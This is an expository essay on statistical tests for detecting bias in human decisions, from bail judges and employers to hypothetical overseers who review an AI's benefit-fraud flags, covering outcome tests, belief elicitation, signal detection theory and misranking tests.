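*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2024) raises a more basic problem. Even a court that knew the marginal outcomes exactly might learn nothing from them about bias.

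In their model, a judge compares the expected cost of releasing a defendant, which is the true risk of misconduct, with the perceived benefit. The judge releases the defendant if the cost is no greater than the benefit, so the perceived benefit acts as a threshold. Measured in the same units as risk, it has three parts:

threshold = expected cost of detention + (true risk − judge's estimate of it) + taste

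The risk threshold at which a judge detains a defendant depends on the cost of detention, the judge's mistakes about risk, and the judge's taste. The cost of detention includes harm to the defendant's job or family. A judge who mistakenly overestimates someone's risk by 10 points behaves like a judge with a threshold 10 points lower. Taste is any personal preference for or against releasing that defendant. All three can vary with race and with anything else the judge notices.

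Canay and colleagues call a judge biased against Black defendants if the threshold is lower for them than for otherwise identical white defendants. They prove that the gap between marginal outcomes can be positive, negative or zero whether or not a judge is biased, and whichever group the bias is against. The test can therefore miss bias, indicate bias where there is none, or get its direction wrong.

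In a made-up example, *v* measures how weak a defendant's ties to work and family are, from 0 to 8. As *v* rises, the defendant's risk rises and the judge's threshold for detention falls, because the judge sees less harm in detaining someone with no job or children. Marginal defendants are those whose risk equals the threshold.

| Judge | Risk (%), white | Risk (%), Black | Threshold (%), white | Threshold (%), Black | Marginal risk, white | Marginal risk, Black |
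|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 20 + 5*v* | 10 + 5*v* | 60 − 5*v* | 60 − 5*v* | 40% | 35% |
| Biased, bias hidden | 10 + 5*v* | 20 + 5*v* | 60 − 5*v* | 50 − 5*v* | 35% | 35% |
| Biased, bias reversed | 10 + 5*v* | 30 + 5*v* | 60 − 5*v* | 50 − 5*v* | 35% | 40% |

The unbiased judge ignores race. In this case, Black defendants are less risky than white defendants at each value of *v*. White defendants reach the threshold at *v* = 4 and Black defendants reach it at *v* = 5. The judge tolerates more risk from the marginal white defendants because they have stronger ties to work and family. The outcome test would wrongly indicate bias against Black defendants.

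The biased judge sets the threshold 10 points lower for Black defendants at every value of *v*. If Black defendants are also 20 points riskier at every value, they reach their threshold at *v* = 2, where the judge is still tolerant. Their marginal risk is then higher than that of white defendants, and the test wrongly indicates bias against white defendants. If Black defendants are 10 points riskier, the two marginal risks are equal and the test indicates no bias.

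A threshold that varies with something the analyst cannot see is enough to cause these failures, even if the two races have equally strong ties to work and family.

### Two assumptions that would rescue the test

The test would work if risk rose with *v*, the threshold did not, and race did not help to predict misconduct among defendants who otherwise looked the same to the judge. If risk were 10 + 5*v* for every defendant, the biased judge's marginal defendants would have risks of 35% (white) and 30% (Black), which would correctly indicate bias. But the judge would then have to see everything related to both race and misconduct. As Canay and colleagues note, a short hearing by video link reveals little about a defendant's resources, motives or social networks.

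The alternative, which economists call the extended Roy model, is to assume that each judge has one fixed threshold per race. The threshold can vary with things that both the judge and the analyst observe, but not with anything that only the judge observes. If the thresholds are 40% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants, the marginal risks are also 40% and 30%, whatever the relationship between risk and *v*.

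This condition is also demanding. A judge who is harsher towards defendants with a certain accent or body weight violates it, even if those traits are unrelated to race. A judge also violates it by being more prejudiced against some Black defendants than others, or by caring whether a defendant has children. The condition also requires that prediction errors not vary with the defendant's other characteristics. Yet Canay and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues suggesting that judges overestimate the risk of people who face a serious charge but have little criminal history, and underestimate it for people with a minor charge and a worse record. Errors in the outcome data can cause the same problem, for example if experienced criminals are better at avoiding rearrest.

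Even if the assumption holds, the test shows only the difference between the total thresholds. Canay and colleagues note that it cannot separate taste from prediction errors or from differences in the perceived cost of detention. A valid test of an overseer could therefore establish a double standard without showing whether it came from deliberate misuse or miscalibrated trust.

The extended Roy model can be tested. If every judge has a fixed threshold, more lenient judges have higher ones, so marginal misconduct must rise steadily with leniency. In the 2020 version of their paper, Canay and colleagues looked at the curves that Arnold, Dobbie and Yang had estimated. The curve for Black defendants was roughly flat, and the one for white defendants may have been falling. This was a visual reading of noisy curves, not a formal test, but it is evidence against the fixed thresholds that the bail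 result needs.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang responded by correcting their formal definition of bias. In the 2020 appendix, a judge is biased against Black defendants if the threshold for the marginal white defendant is higher than the threshold for the marginal Black defendant. The test then works by definition, since marginal risk equals the threshold. But the two marginal defendants may differ in other ways. Canay and colleagues object that a judge who ignores race entirely can therefore count as biased, and the unbiased judge in the table would count as biased under this definition.

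### A different definition of bias

*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) defends the test by defining bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination. A judge is unbiased in this sense if the judge's decisions could have come from accurately predicting misconduct using some set of information, including race, and applying a single threshold to those predictions. The analyst doesn't have to know what the information was.

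If an accurate judge applies the same 35% risk threshold to everyone, the marginal defendants are those whose risk the judge puts at exactly 35%. Because the judge is accurate, 35% of the white defendants and 35% of the Black defendants in that group would commit misconduct. Unequal marginal outcomes therefore rule out accurate statistical discrimination.

The definitions give different results for judges who miss information. Suppose a judge forgets to ask a question that would have split a group of defendants with a 35% risk into some at 20% and others at 50%. Compared with a fully informed judge, this one seems to apply different thresholds to different people, so the extended Roy model fails. Under Hull's definition the judge is still unbiased, because 35% was an accurate prediction given what the judge knew.

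The way marginal misconduct changes as a judge releases more people provides further information:

| As the judge releases more people, marginal misconduct | Equal marginal outcomes | Unequal marginal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always rises | Accurate statistical discrimination | Taste-based discrimination |
| does not always rise | Wrong beliefs or a different goal | Wrong beliefs or a different goal |

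Hull says that these labels describe how a judge's decisions can be rationalised, not what the judge was thinking. A judge who uses a 35% threshold for everybody but overestimates every Black defendant's risk by 10 percentage points makes the same decisions as an accurate judge who uses a threshold of 25% for Black defendants and 35% for everybody else. Both would get the label "taste-based discrimination", although only the second judge has a taste for discrimination.

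The unbiased judge from the earlier table also gets that label. That judge releases exactly the same people as one who ignores work and family and applies thresholds of 40% to white defendants and 35% to Black defendants. Canay and colleagues want a definition that distinguishes these two judges. Hull accepts that their decisions cannot distinguish them, and asks only whether accurate predictions and a single threshold could have produced those decisions. Hull's approach may be enough for an office that wants to know whether something has gone wrong, but not for one deciding whether to train or dismiss the overseer.

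Equal marginal outcomes do not rule out bias either. Hull describes research on Texas traffic stops in which the marginal test indicated no bias, even though troopers searched minority drivers more often than white drivers who were equally likely to carry contraband. Among drivers who looked alike in the data, the troopers seemed to choose whom to search more or less at random, but they searched minority drivers at a higher rate. When the choice is random, the marginal hit rate equals the average hit rate, so the extra searches did not change it.

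### Comparing people who pose the same risk

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, measure something broader. They compare how often judges release white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. If *m* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, the measure is

(1 − *m*) × (gap in release rates among those who would behave) + *m* × (gap among those who would not)

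Nobody observes how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so researchers estimated average risk for each race by extrapolating from the most lenient judges. In New York City, about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the other third reflected differences in that potential.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull divide the discrimination by source using a model in which each judge receives a noisy signal of a defendant's risk. Both the quality of the signal and the threshold can differ by judge and by race. If average risk or signal quality differs by race, accurate judges with a single threshold can still produce a gap, which is statistical discrimination. Unequal treatment at the margin is racial bias. The researchers found evidence of both kinds of discrimination. The division relies on assumptions about the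 distribution of the signals, and Hull notes that the model allows judges to have mistaken beliefs, so its "racial bias" may come from these rather than from taste.

The same measure works for an AI's recommendations. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applied it to a machine-learning algorithm that did not use race as an input when making recommendations in New York bail cases. The algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations. The recommendations were hypothetical, so the result does not show how judges would respond to them.

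A benefits office could calculate the measure for both the AI's flags and the final decisions. In the earlier example, the AI flags 20% of honest southern claims and 5% of honest northern ones, but 80% of fraudulent claims in both districts. With a fraud rate of 10%, the measure for the AI is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 0 = 13.5 points. If the figure for final decisions were 18 points, the overseers would be adding to the disparity, and if it were 9 they would be reducing it, but the office could not infer their motives from either figure.

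### When the overseer has seen a recommendation

The bail studies do not test how these methods perform when people oversee an AI. The applications below are reasoning from the theorems.

A recommendation can change the perceived benefit of a decision as well as the overseer's estimate of risk. Suppose overseers must justify every override in writing, or expect less blame for a mistake that the AI also made. An overseer might then freeze flagged claims at a 30% risk of fraud but unflagged ones only at 50%. The threshold now depends on whether the claim was flagged, not just on the claimant's district, which violates the extended Roy model if the analyst ignores the recommendation.

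Suppose the overseer applies those two thresholds equally in both districts. If 80% of marginal southern claims are flagged, the hit rate for all marginal southern claims is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%. If only 40% of marginal northern claims are flagged, the northern rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 42%. The office would wrongly conclude that the overseer applies a lower standard of evidence to southerners.

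The solution is to compare flagged claims only with other flagged claims, and unflagged claims only with other unflagged ones. This is valid in the extended Roy model because the overseer and the analyst both see the flag. In the example, the marginal hit rates are then 30% in both districts for flagged claims and 50% in both for unflagged ones. If the overseer sees a numerical score, the office may have to compare claims within narrow bands of scores. This method does not work if the threshold also varies with things missing from the records, such as how desperate a claimant sounded on the phone.

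Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so using a quarter of the claims doubles the standard error. With data like those from Miami and Philadelphia, a standard error of 10 points would become 20.

Overseers may also differ little within one of the groups. In the bail data, Arnold and colleagues found that a judge who was 10 points more lenient overall had a release rate about 6 points higher for defendants accused of misdemeanours, but only about 1 point higher for those accused of violent crimes. If nearly every overseer follows nearly every flag, there will be hardly any marginal flagged claims to study.

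The marginal test has a different problem when the office itself sets the rule, such as the score above which the system automatically freezes a claim. *Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) shows that the test can fail if people know the rule and adjust their behaviour to it. An unprejudiced office would consider how much each threshold deters fraud, so if northerners and southerners respond differently, it could have good reason to choose thresholds with different marginal hit rates. A valid test would also need an estimate of how much the threshold changes the amount of fraud in each district.

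### Overseers who differ in trust or skill

Monotonicity is plausible if overseers agree about which claims are most suspicious and differ only in how much suspicion they tolerate. It fails easily when some of them trust the AI and others don't. Suppose two overseers each receive 1,000 comparable southern claims, of which the AI flags 260:

| Claims frozen | Trusting overseer | Sceptical overseer | Difference |
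|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 260 (80 fraudulent) | 100 (70 fraudulent) | 160 (10 fraudulent) |
| Unflagged | 0 | 100 (15 fraudulent) | −100 (−15 fraudulent) |
| All | 260 (80 fraudulent) | 200 (85 fraudulent) | 60 (−5 fraudulent) |

The trusting overseer freezes 60 more claims but catches five fewer frauds, which gives a marginal hit rate of −8%. A hit rate can't be negative, so the office would know that something was wrong. But if the sceptical overseer had caught 62 frauds, the same calculation would have given 18 in 60, or 30%. This looks reasonable but is just as meaningless, because the 60 extra claims are the difference between the 160 that only the trusting overseer freezes and the 100 that only the sceptical one freezes.

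Separating flagged from unflagged claims helps here as well, because monotonicity can hold within each group even though it fails overall. Among flagged claims, the trusting overseer freezes every claim that the sceptical one does and 160 more, of which 10 (6%) are fraudulent. The sceptical overseer is stricter among unflagged claims.

Differences in skill are harder to deal with. Two overseers may freeze the same number of flagged claims but choose different ones because one is better at spotting forged documents. Hull notes that judges probably differ in skill too, and that the New York research found sizeable differences in their ability to predict misconduct. The model used in that research can allow for such differences, but only with extra statistical assumptions.

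Ideally, Hull would induce the same person to be stricter or more lenient with a random set of cases, rather than compare decision makers. The office could ask each overseer to freeze slightly more claims in randomly chosen weeks and check what the extra claims turn out to be. It would then no longer need to assume monotonicity across overseers. An overseer's threshold could still depend on the phone call, though, and the request might change how carefully they read the files.

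### The data a marginal test needs

Besides the records that hit-rate tests use, the office needs to know for every claim, including those that overseers pay:

- the rule that assigned it to an overseer, with the date, shift and team within which assignment was quasi-random
- any rule about justifying overrides that applied at the time
- other visible features that might affect the threshold, such as the size of the claim or signs of hardship

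The test also needs many overseers who differ in strictness within each group and each type of recommendation. With only a few, the extra claims that a stricter overseer freezes will include some that are far from marginal. In a 2017 draft, Arnold and colleagues calculated that the limited number of judges could bias their estimate by at most 1.1 percentage points. An office with five overseers could face a much larger error.

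## Why wrong beliefs can look like prejudice

An overseer with a wrong belief can fail a marginal outcome test in exactly the same way as a prejudiced one. Bohren and colleagues (2025) show that this problem affects every test that relies only on decisions and outcomes, because many combinations of preferences and beliefs lead to the same decisions. Outcome data can at most show that a decision maker has wrong beliefs, prejudice, or both.

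### Two overseers with identical records

Suppose two groups of claimants, A and B, have the same figures as the north and south districts earlier. In each group, 10% of claims are fraudulent and the AI flags 80% of those, but it also wrongly flags 5% of honest claims in group A and 20% in group B. So 64% of the flags in group A are correct, compared with 31% in group B.

A mistaken overseer believes the AI wrongly flags 5% of honest claims in both groups, while an informed overseer knows the true rates but applies a lower threshold to group B.

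| | Mistaken overseer | Informed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of fraud if flagged, A | 64% | 64% |
| Believed chance of fraud if flagged, B | 64% | 31% |
| Threshold, A | 50% | 50% |
| Threshold, B | 50% | 30% |
| Decision on flagged claims | Freeze all | Freeze all |
| Hit rate, A | 64% | 64% |
| Hit rate, B | 31% | 31% |

Both overseers pay all the unflagged claims, so their records are identical, and more claims would not help tell them apart. But if the office supplied the true error rates, only the mistaken overseer would start paying B's flagged claims.

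The mistaken overseer holds the same belief about a flag in either group, applies the same threshold and makes the same decision. Honest members of group B still lose their money four times as often as honest members of group A, because the AI makes more mistakes about them and the overseer hasn't noticed. Someone applying Becker's outcome test would conclude from the gap in hit rates that the overseer uses a lower standard of evidence for group B.

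These records could even come from an accurate, unprejudiced overseer. Someone who knows the true rates and uses a 30% threshold for everybody would also freeze every flagged claim. To rule this out, the office needs to know where the overseer switches from paying to freezing in each group, which it can't learn from a yes-or-no flag. Bohren and colleagues assume that the researcher has this information, for example because the decision maker sees a numerical score. They prove that even then, the data do not separate prejudice from wrong beliefs.

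### Isodiscrimination curves

Their model concerns hiring without AI. An employer sees each applicant's test score and group, either M or F. The employer estimates the applicant's productivity by combining the score with the average they believe the group to have, then hires anyone whose estimate reaches a threshold. In one of their numerical illustrations, the score gets 80% of the weight:

estimate = 0.2 × believed group average + 0.8 × score

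For group M, the employer believes the average is 5 and uses a threshold of 6. Applicants from M therefore need a score of 6.25, since 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 6. Suppose a researcher finds that applicants from F need 6.75. Here are three of the many employers who would require that score:

| Believed average of F | Threshold for F | Preference against F |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | Yes |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | Yes, but weaker |
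| 3 | 6.0 | None |

If the researcher plots the believed average against the threshold and joins these points, the result is an isodiscrimination curve, which contains every combination of belief and preference that produces the same discrimination. Bohren and colleagues compare it to an indifference curve, which joins the bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally. The researcher can use hiring data to tell which curve an employer is on, but not where on the curve. Beliefs about how widely productivity varies, or how informative the test is, add more combinations.

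Suppose the researcher also learns that F's true average is 4.5. A researcher who assumes that employers have accurate beliefs will choose the middle row and infer a moderate preference against F. But the employer has no such preference if they think the average is 3, and a stronger one if they think it is 5.

The researcher can still conclude that this employer must have a wrong belief, a prejudice or both. With the true averages, applicants who only just get hired have an expected productivity of 6.0 in group M and 6.3 in group F, whereas an accurate employer without a prejudice would have made these equal. Equal figures would not have ruled these out, because a wrong belief and a preference can cancel out. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer who exaggerates a group's shortcomings but favours it for entry-level jobs. The hiring decisions might look accurate and fair, but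 the same employer could later promote too few of the group's members.

The most relevant of these mistakes for AI oversight is a wrong belief about how informative the signal is. Its effect depends on what the decision maker would do without a signal. The benefits office pays a claim unless something looks wrong, so an overseer who distrusts the AI's flags on group B will pay more of B's claims. If the office refused every claim until the AI cleared it, the same distrust would lead the overseer to refuse more of B's claims. Distrusting an AI's judgements about a group is therefore poor evidence of hostility towards that group.

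Economists mostly ignored wrong beliefs until recently. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination that ten leading economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination and 49 tested whether it came from taste or from statistical reasoning. Only 11 discussed the possibility of inaccurate beliefs, and seven tested for them. The reviewers think inaccurate beliefs are a reasonable alternative explanation in nearly all the other cases.

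### The same ambiguity in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a common way to analyse yes-or-no judgements in psychology. It separates how well people can tell cases apart, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they demand before saying yes, called the response criterion. Both come from two figures. For the benefits office, the detection rate is the share of fraudulent claims that the overseer freezes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest claims that the overseer freezes:

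sensitivity = Z(detection rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [Z(detection rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so Z(50%) = 0. A lower criterion means the person needs less evidence to say yes.

Both overseers in the example freeze 80% of fraudulent claims in each group, plus 5% of honest claims in group A and 20% in group B. That gives a criterion of 0.40 for A and 0 for B. The mistaken overseer seems to demand less evidence against group B, despite using a 50% threshold for both groups.

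The criterion combines beliefs and aims for a simple reason. A flag on a claim from group B is four times as likely if the claim is fraudulent as if it is honest (80% against 20%). An overseer should freeze the claim if this ratio is at least

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

where *p* is the share of claims the overseer believes to be fraudulent and *t* is the threshold. With *p* = 10% and *t* = 50%, the ratio has to reach 9, so the overseer pays. An overseer who cares less about honest claimants, with *t* = 25%, needs a ratio of only 3. So does an overseer who keeps the 50% threshold but thinks that 25% of claims are fraudulent. Their criteria are identical.

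Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this theory to study AI advice. In their study, 290 people in the UK, recruited online, judged whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The criterion was 0.19 lower for people who got only a recommendation than for people working alone, and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people working alone.

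Benk and Miller interpret this as a lower threshold for sufficient evidence. But the participants may have wanted as much certainty as before and counted the recommendation as part of the evidence, or they may have come to think that themes were more common. The participants had no apparent reason to want either answer, so a lower criterion can arise without a harmful aim. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. That seems premature for professional overseers, since it rests on differences in knowledge among lay people doing word puzzles.

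### Asking overseers what they believe

Bohren and colleagues propose three ways to tell wrong beliefs from prejudice, and the most direct is to ask people what they believe. If a researcher knows the score at which an employer starts hiring and everything the employer believes about the group and the test, only one threshold is consistent with both. The researcher still needs outcome data to find out whether the beliefs are correct.

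The benefits office could ask its overseers how many of every 100 flagged claims from each group are fraudulent. For group B, the mistaken overseer would answer 64 and the informed one 31. An overseer who answers 31 and still freezes the claims must have a threshold of 31% or less. One who answers 64 and freezes them could have any threshold up to 64%, so the office would also need to ask about claims with lower scores to find out how small a chance of fraud the overseer will act on.

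General questions about trust are a poor substitute for asking people for numerical estimates. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed an AI's recommendations, which leaves over four-fifths of the variation in that behavior unexplained. A trust score also can't be compared with the AI's error rate.

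Bohren and colleagues tested their approach in a hiring experiment, again without AI. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to act as workers and answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 worker profiles, which listed gender, age, nationality and details such as a favourite film, and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. A computer then drew a random price for one of these workers. If the employer had offered more than that price, they hired the worker at the random price and earned one cent per correct answer. Employers therefore had a reason to offer what they thought the worker was worth.

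The employers then estimated the average number of correct answers for each group. Since an answer was worth a cent, the gaps are roughly comparable:

| Gap | Wage offers (cents) | Actual correct answers | Believed correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Younger minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Employers offered Indian workers more than Americans, even though the Indians did no better. An analyst who assumed the employers had accurate beliefs about performance would conclude that they were prejudiced against Americans. But the employers expected Indians to do so much better that this more than explained the higher offers. After accounting for that expectation, offers to Indians were 0.58 cents lower, which if anything suggests a slight preference against Indians.

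For gender, an analyst using the usual method would infer a prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents, because men's lead in offers was smaller than their lead in performance. Using the employers' own beliefs reduces the estimate to 0.84 cents. Bohren and colleagues doubt that even the remainder is hostility, since some employers may have thought it fair to pay men and women similar wages. The informed overseer in the benefits office might likewise have nothing against group B but think that everyone with a flag should get the same treatment, even though the flags are less reliable for some people than for others.

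The employers might have invented beliefs to justify their earlier offers. To check, the researchers paid half of them for accurate estimates, and the answers barely changed. This suggests that employers in the anonymous experiment reported what they believed. It is less reassuring about an overseer whose job depends on the answer, because one who wants to harm group B has every reason to claim to believe the flags. The office would do better to collect estimates routinely, before it suspects anybody, and reward accuracy.

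The experiment also explains averages much better than individual behavior. Across employers, beliefs about a group correlated with the wages offered to its members at only 0.10 to 0.15. An office that found a correlation this weak could say little about why a particular overseer froze a claim.

### Giving overseers more signals

Another approach is to vary how much evidence people see about each case. As evidence accumulates, beliefs about the group matter less, but a preference does not fade in the same way. Take two of the employers from the earlier table, who each require a score half a point higher from group F than from group M. One wrongly believes that F's average is 3, while the other believes it is 5 but sets a higher threshold for F. If they see four scores per applicant instead of one, the gap in the average score they require shrinks to 0.125 points for the mistaken employer,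 but only to 0.425 for the prejudiced one.

In the model, comparing an employer's decisions at two different amounts of evidence identifies the employer's thresholds but not which belief is wrong. An employer who only underrates a group's average can respond to extra scores in exactly the same way as one who also misjudges how widely its members vary.

The extra signals must be of the same kind. If an employer sees school records as well as test scores, they may have a separate wrong belief about one group's school records. For the benefits office, the equivalent of more test scores would be several independent checks of a claim, all with the same error rates. Running the AI repeatedly on the same documents would not provide independent checks, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

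Yes-or-no flags are coarse evidence even when the checks are independent, so the mistaken and informed overseers would make the same decisions about group B with one, two or three checks. They would first disagree when two of four checks raised a flag. The mistaken overseer, acting in good faith, would put the chance of fraud at 56% and freeze the claim, while the informed one would correctly put it at 10% and pay.

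More information also doesn't always narrow a gap caused by wrong beliefs. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that have no prejudice but may misjudge how skilled a group is. Extra information makes the misjudgement less important, but it also changes how firms assign tasks to workers, which can widen the pay gap between two equally skilled groups. Outside the simpler hiring model, then, a gap that persists as evidence accumulates does not prove prejudice.

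### Supplying the correct figures

The remaining approach is to tell people the truth and see whether their decisions change. Bohren and colleagues gave the employers in their study the actual average scores by gender, nationality and age, then showed them ten more profiles. The extra pay for Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 to 1.07 cents, but discrimination by gender probably increased. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to about 1.69 cents, because employers had underestimated the difference in performance.

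This is decent evidence that wrong beliefs explained much of the preference for Indian workers. However, the researchers did not measure beliefs a second time, and some employers may have guessed what the experiment was about. Practice seems unlikely to explain the result, since average offers hardly changed between the first ten profiles and the next ten, before the employers received any information.

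The benefits office could give its overseers a similar table showing that 64% of flagged claims from group A and 31% of those from group B are fraudulent. The mistaken overseer should start overriding flags on group B. The informed overseer has no reason to change, except perhaps to avoid suspicion. An overseer who knows the office is watching for a reaction can fake one, so the office should also check whether the change lasts.

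A lack of reaction to accurate information is harder to interpret. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) told evaluators exactly what share of the men and women in a pool of candidates had passed a maths and science test. Evaluators then judged whether each candidate had passed, and could buy up to five informative but imperfect signals about that person for five cents each. They still relied on stereotypes. If 60% of men had passed, evaluators rated a man more highly when only 40% of women had passed than when 60% of women had, although the women's results gave no information about him. Women got the same advantage when they were the stronger group, so a dislike of women can't explain the pattern.

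The evaluators also bought too little information. In nearly a quarter of cases they bought none, although a perfect reasoner would always have bought at least three signals. Those with the most biased first impressions were the least likely to seek more information. Evaluators who had to view all five signals made mistakes in 16% of cases, compared with 25% of cases for those who could choose how many to view.

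Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that people who knew an AI's error rates used its recommendations in much the same way as people who didn't. So if an overseer keeps freezing B's flagged claims after reading the table, the office can't conclude that the overseer wants to harm anyone, because they may never have worked out what the figures mean for each claim.

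### Convenient errors

Some people hold a wrong belief because it suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If the belief comes from hostility, Bohren and colleagues expect the person to ignore correct information. On that view, anyone who doesn't respond to correct information should be classed as prejudiced.

Eyting (2022), in *Why do we Discriminate?*, looked more closely at people who do not respond. In his experiments, 1,338 Americans repeatedly chose between two workers of different races and earned a bonus if they picked the more productive one. He selected the workers so that each racial group had the same distribution of productivity, and told the participants so. Some participants instead saw the same workers labelled as "triangles" and "diamonds". In choices between Asian and Hispanic workers, participants who saw the real labels discriminated against Hispanic workers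 even though they knew the groups were equally productive.

That result alone is ambiguous because, without information about individuals, participants lost nothing on average by always choosing the Asian worker, so even a slight preference could have decided their choice. Their use of information is stronger evidence. In one version, participants received a message about which worker was better from a source that might be lying, and they could ask for more information. They were more likely to ask if the first message contradicted the belief they seemed to favour. When Eyting made the information less ambiguous, discrimination fell. Participants who simply disliked Hispanic workers should have discriminated just as much however ambiguous the information was. If they were honestly mistaken, they should have changed their choices after seeing the group figures.

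Self-interest can lead people to think badly of a group even if they didn't dislike it before. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A note on motivated cognition and discriminatory beliefs*, found that people think less of a group if they need to justify taking money from it. In a representative sample of 1,200 German adults, some could take money from a €50 donation to a pro-immigrant organisation and keep 50 cents for every euro they took, according to *motivated cognition drives discriminatory beliefs*, a summary by IZA, the labour economics institute where Zimmermann works.

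An overseer who earns a bonus for every frozen claim has a similar reason to believe the AI's flags. This overseer might sincerely say that 64% of flagged claims from group B are fraudulent, which looks like an honest mistake. If they then learn that the true figure is 31%, they might decide that the investigators must have missed a lot of fraud and carry on, which looks like prejudice. The office could check whether the bonus is influencing the estimates. If overseers without the bonus estimate the risk correctly from the same figures, or if the estimates improve once the bonus ends, the bonus is a better explanation for the mistakes than confusion.

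Such a belief counts as error if the harmful decisions would stop once the overseer could no longer avoid the truth, and as intent if they would continue. Suppose the office makes the truth hard to avoid by sending overseers the investigators' finding on every claim they freeze and asking them to record their own hit rate each month. An overseer who then stops freezing B's flagged claims had miscalibrated trust, even if the belief began for self-serving reasons. If the overseer accepts the 31% but keeps freezing those claims, the belief was only a cover for other reasons.

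An overseer in the first position may still deserve blame. The title of a 2023 paper by Cusimano and Lombrozo, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, suggests that some people know they are distorting the evidence and think it acceptable. Someone who skips the error reports because the answer might be unwelcome has made a choice, even if their later beliefs about the flags are sincere. The office might reasonably reprimand them for it. But abolishing the bonus and making the figures hard to ignore would protect group B most effectively, since a lecture on error rates would not remove the reason for the belief.

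## Comparing overseers' choices with the risks they faced

An overseer under suspicion may lie about what they believe, so two newer methods look for mistakes in the decisions themselves. One checks whether someone with accurate beliefs could have made the same choices for any ordinary reason. The other compares the overseer's results with what the AI would have achieved alone.

### Choices that no threshold can justify

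Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, allows that a decision maker's apparent mistake may have a reasonable explanation. A judge, for example, may have noticed something in the courtroom, or may mind one type of error more than the analyst does. Rambachan therefore looks for patterns of decisions that would make no sense regardless of what the decision maker noticed or how they weighed the errors.

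Suppose an overseer at the benefits office handles two types of southern claim. Some have a missing document, and others ask for payment into a new bank account:

| Southern claims, per 100 | Frozen | Fraudulent among frozen | Paid | Fraudulent among paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 | unknown |
| New bank account | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | at least 28 (35%) |

An accurate overseer with a single threshold freezes a claim only if its chance of fraud is at least as high as the threshold, and pays it only if the chance is no higher. The frozen claims with a missing document had an average chance of 20%, so the threshold can't be above 20%. The paid claims with a new account averaged at least 35%, so the threshold can't be below 35%. No threshold satisfies both conditions, and Rambachan calls this a misranking. The office would have caught more fraud with the same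 number of freezes if the overseer had frozen some of the claims with new accounts instead of some of those with missing documents.

Private information can't explain the overseer's choices if their beliefs were accurate. They may have learned something about every claimant by phone, but their average belief across the frozen claims would still have to equal the hit rate. Because all of these claims come from the south, a lower threshold for southerners would explain why the overseer froze so many of them, but not why they froze the safer ones first.

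### What the test has to assume

The 35% comes from a stricter colleague, who receives comparable claims because assignment is quasi-random. Out of 100 claims with a new bank account, the colleague freezes 70 and investigators find 40 frauds, so at least 40 in every 100 such claims are fraudulent. The first overseer caught 12 frauds and must have paid at least 28 fraudulent claims, which is 35% of the 80 claims paid. This calculation doesn't need the monotonicity assumption behind marginal outcome tests, because it works even if the two overseers disagree about which claims look suspicious.

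Without such a lower limit, the office could prove nothing, because the overseer might have known from perfect private information that all 80 paid claims were honest. A threshold of 20% would then fit every decision.

Rambachan's method also needs an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that certain characteristics, here the missing document and the new account, can change what the overseer believes about a claim but not the threshold. If the overseer could have a separate threshold for each type of claim, thresholds of 15% for missing documents and 50% for new accounts would justify everything in the table. Rambachan proves more generally that accurate beliefs can explain any pattern of decisions if every recorded characteristic may affect the threshold, or if the missing outcomes could take any value.

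An analyst can base the restriction on earlier research or on rules about what ought not to matter, and can also try several versions to see how the result changes. Rambachan attributes earlier impossibility results, including that of Bohren and colleagues, to settings in which no characteristic affected only beliefs. But the restriction does not remove the ambiguity about the group itself. If the district may affect the threshold, a wrong belief about all southern claims can still be mistaken for a lower threshold.

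Deliberate misuse can produce a misranking too. Suppose a gang that uses new bank accounts bribes the overseer, who pays its claims knowing exactly how risky they are. The bribe makes the overseer's threshold depend on the type of account, which the exclusion restriction rules out, so the records could be identical to those in the table. Rambachan also assumes that decision makers see both kinds of error as undesirable, so an overseer who enjoyed freezing honest people's money could count as mistaken. A failed test therefore means that either the overseer's beliefs are wrong or their aims violate one of the analyst's assumptions.

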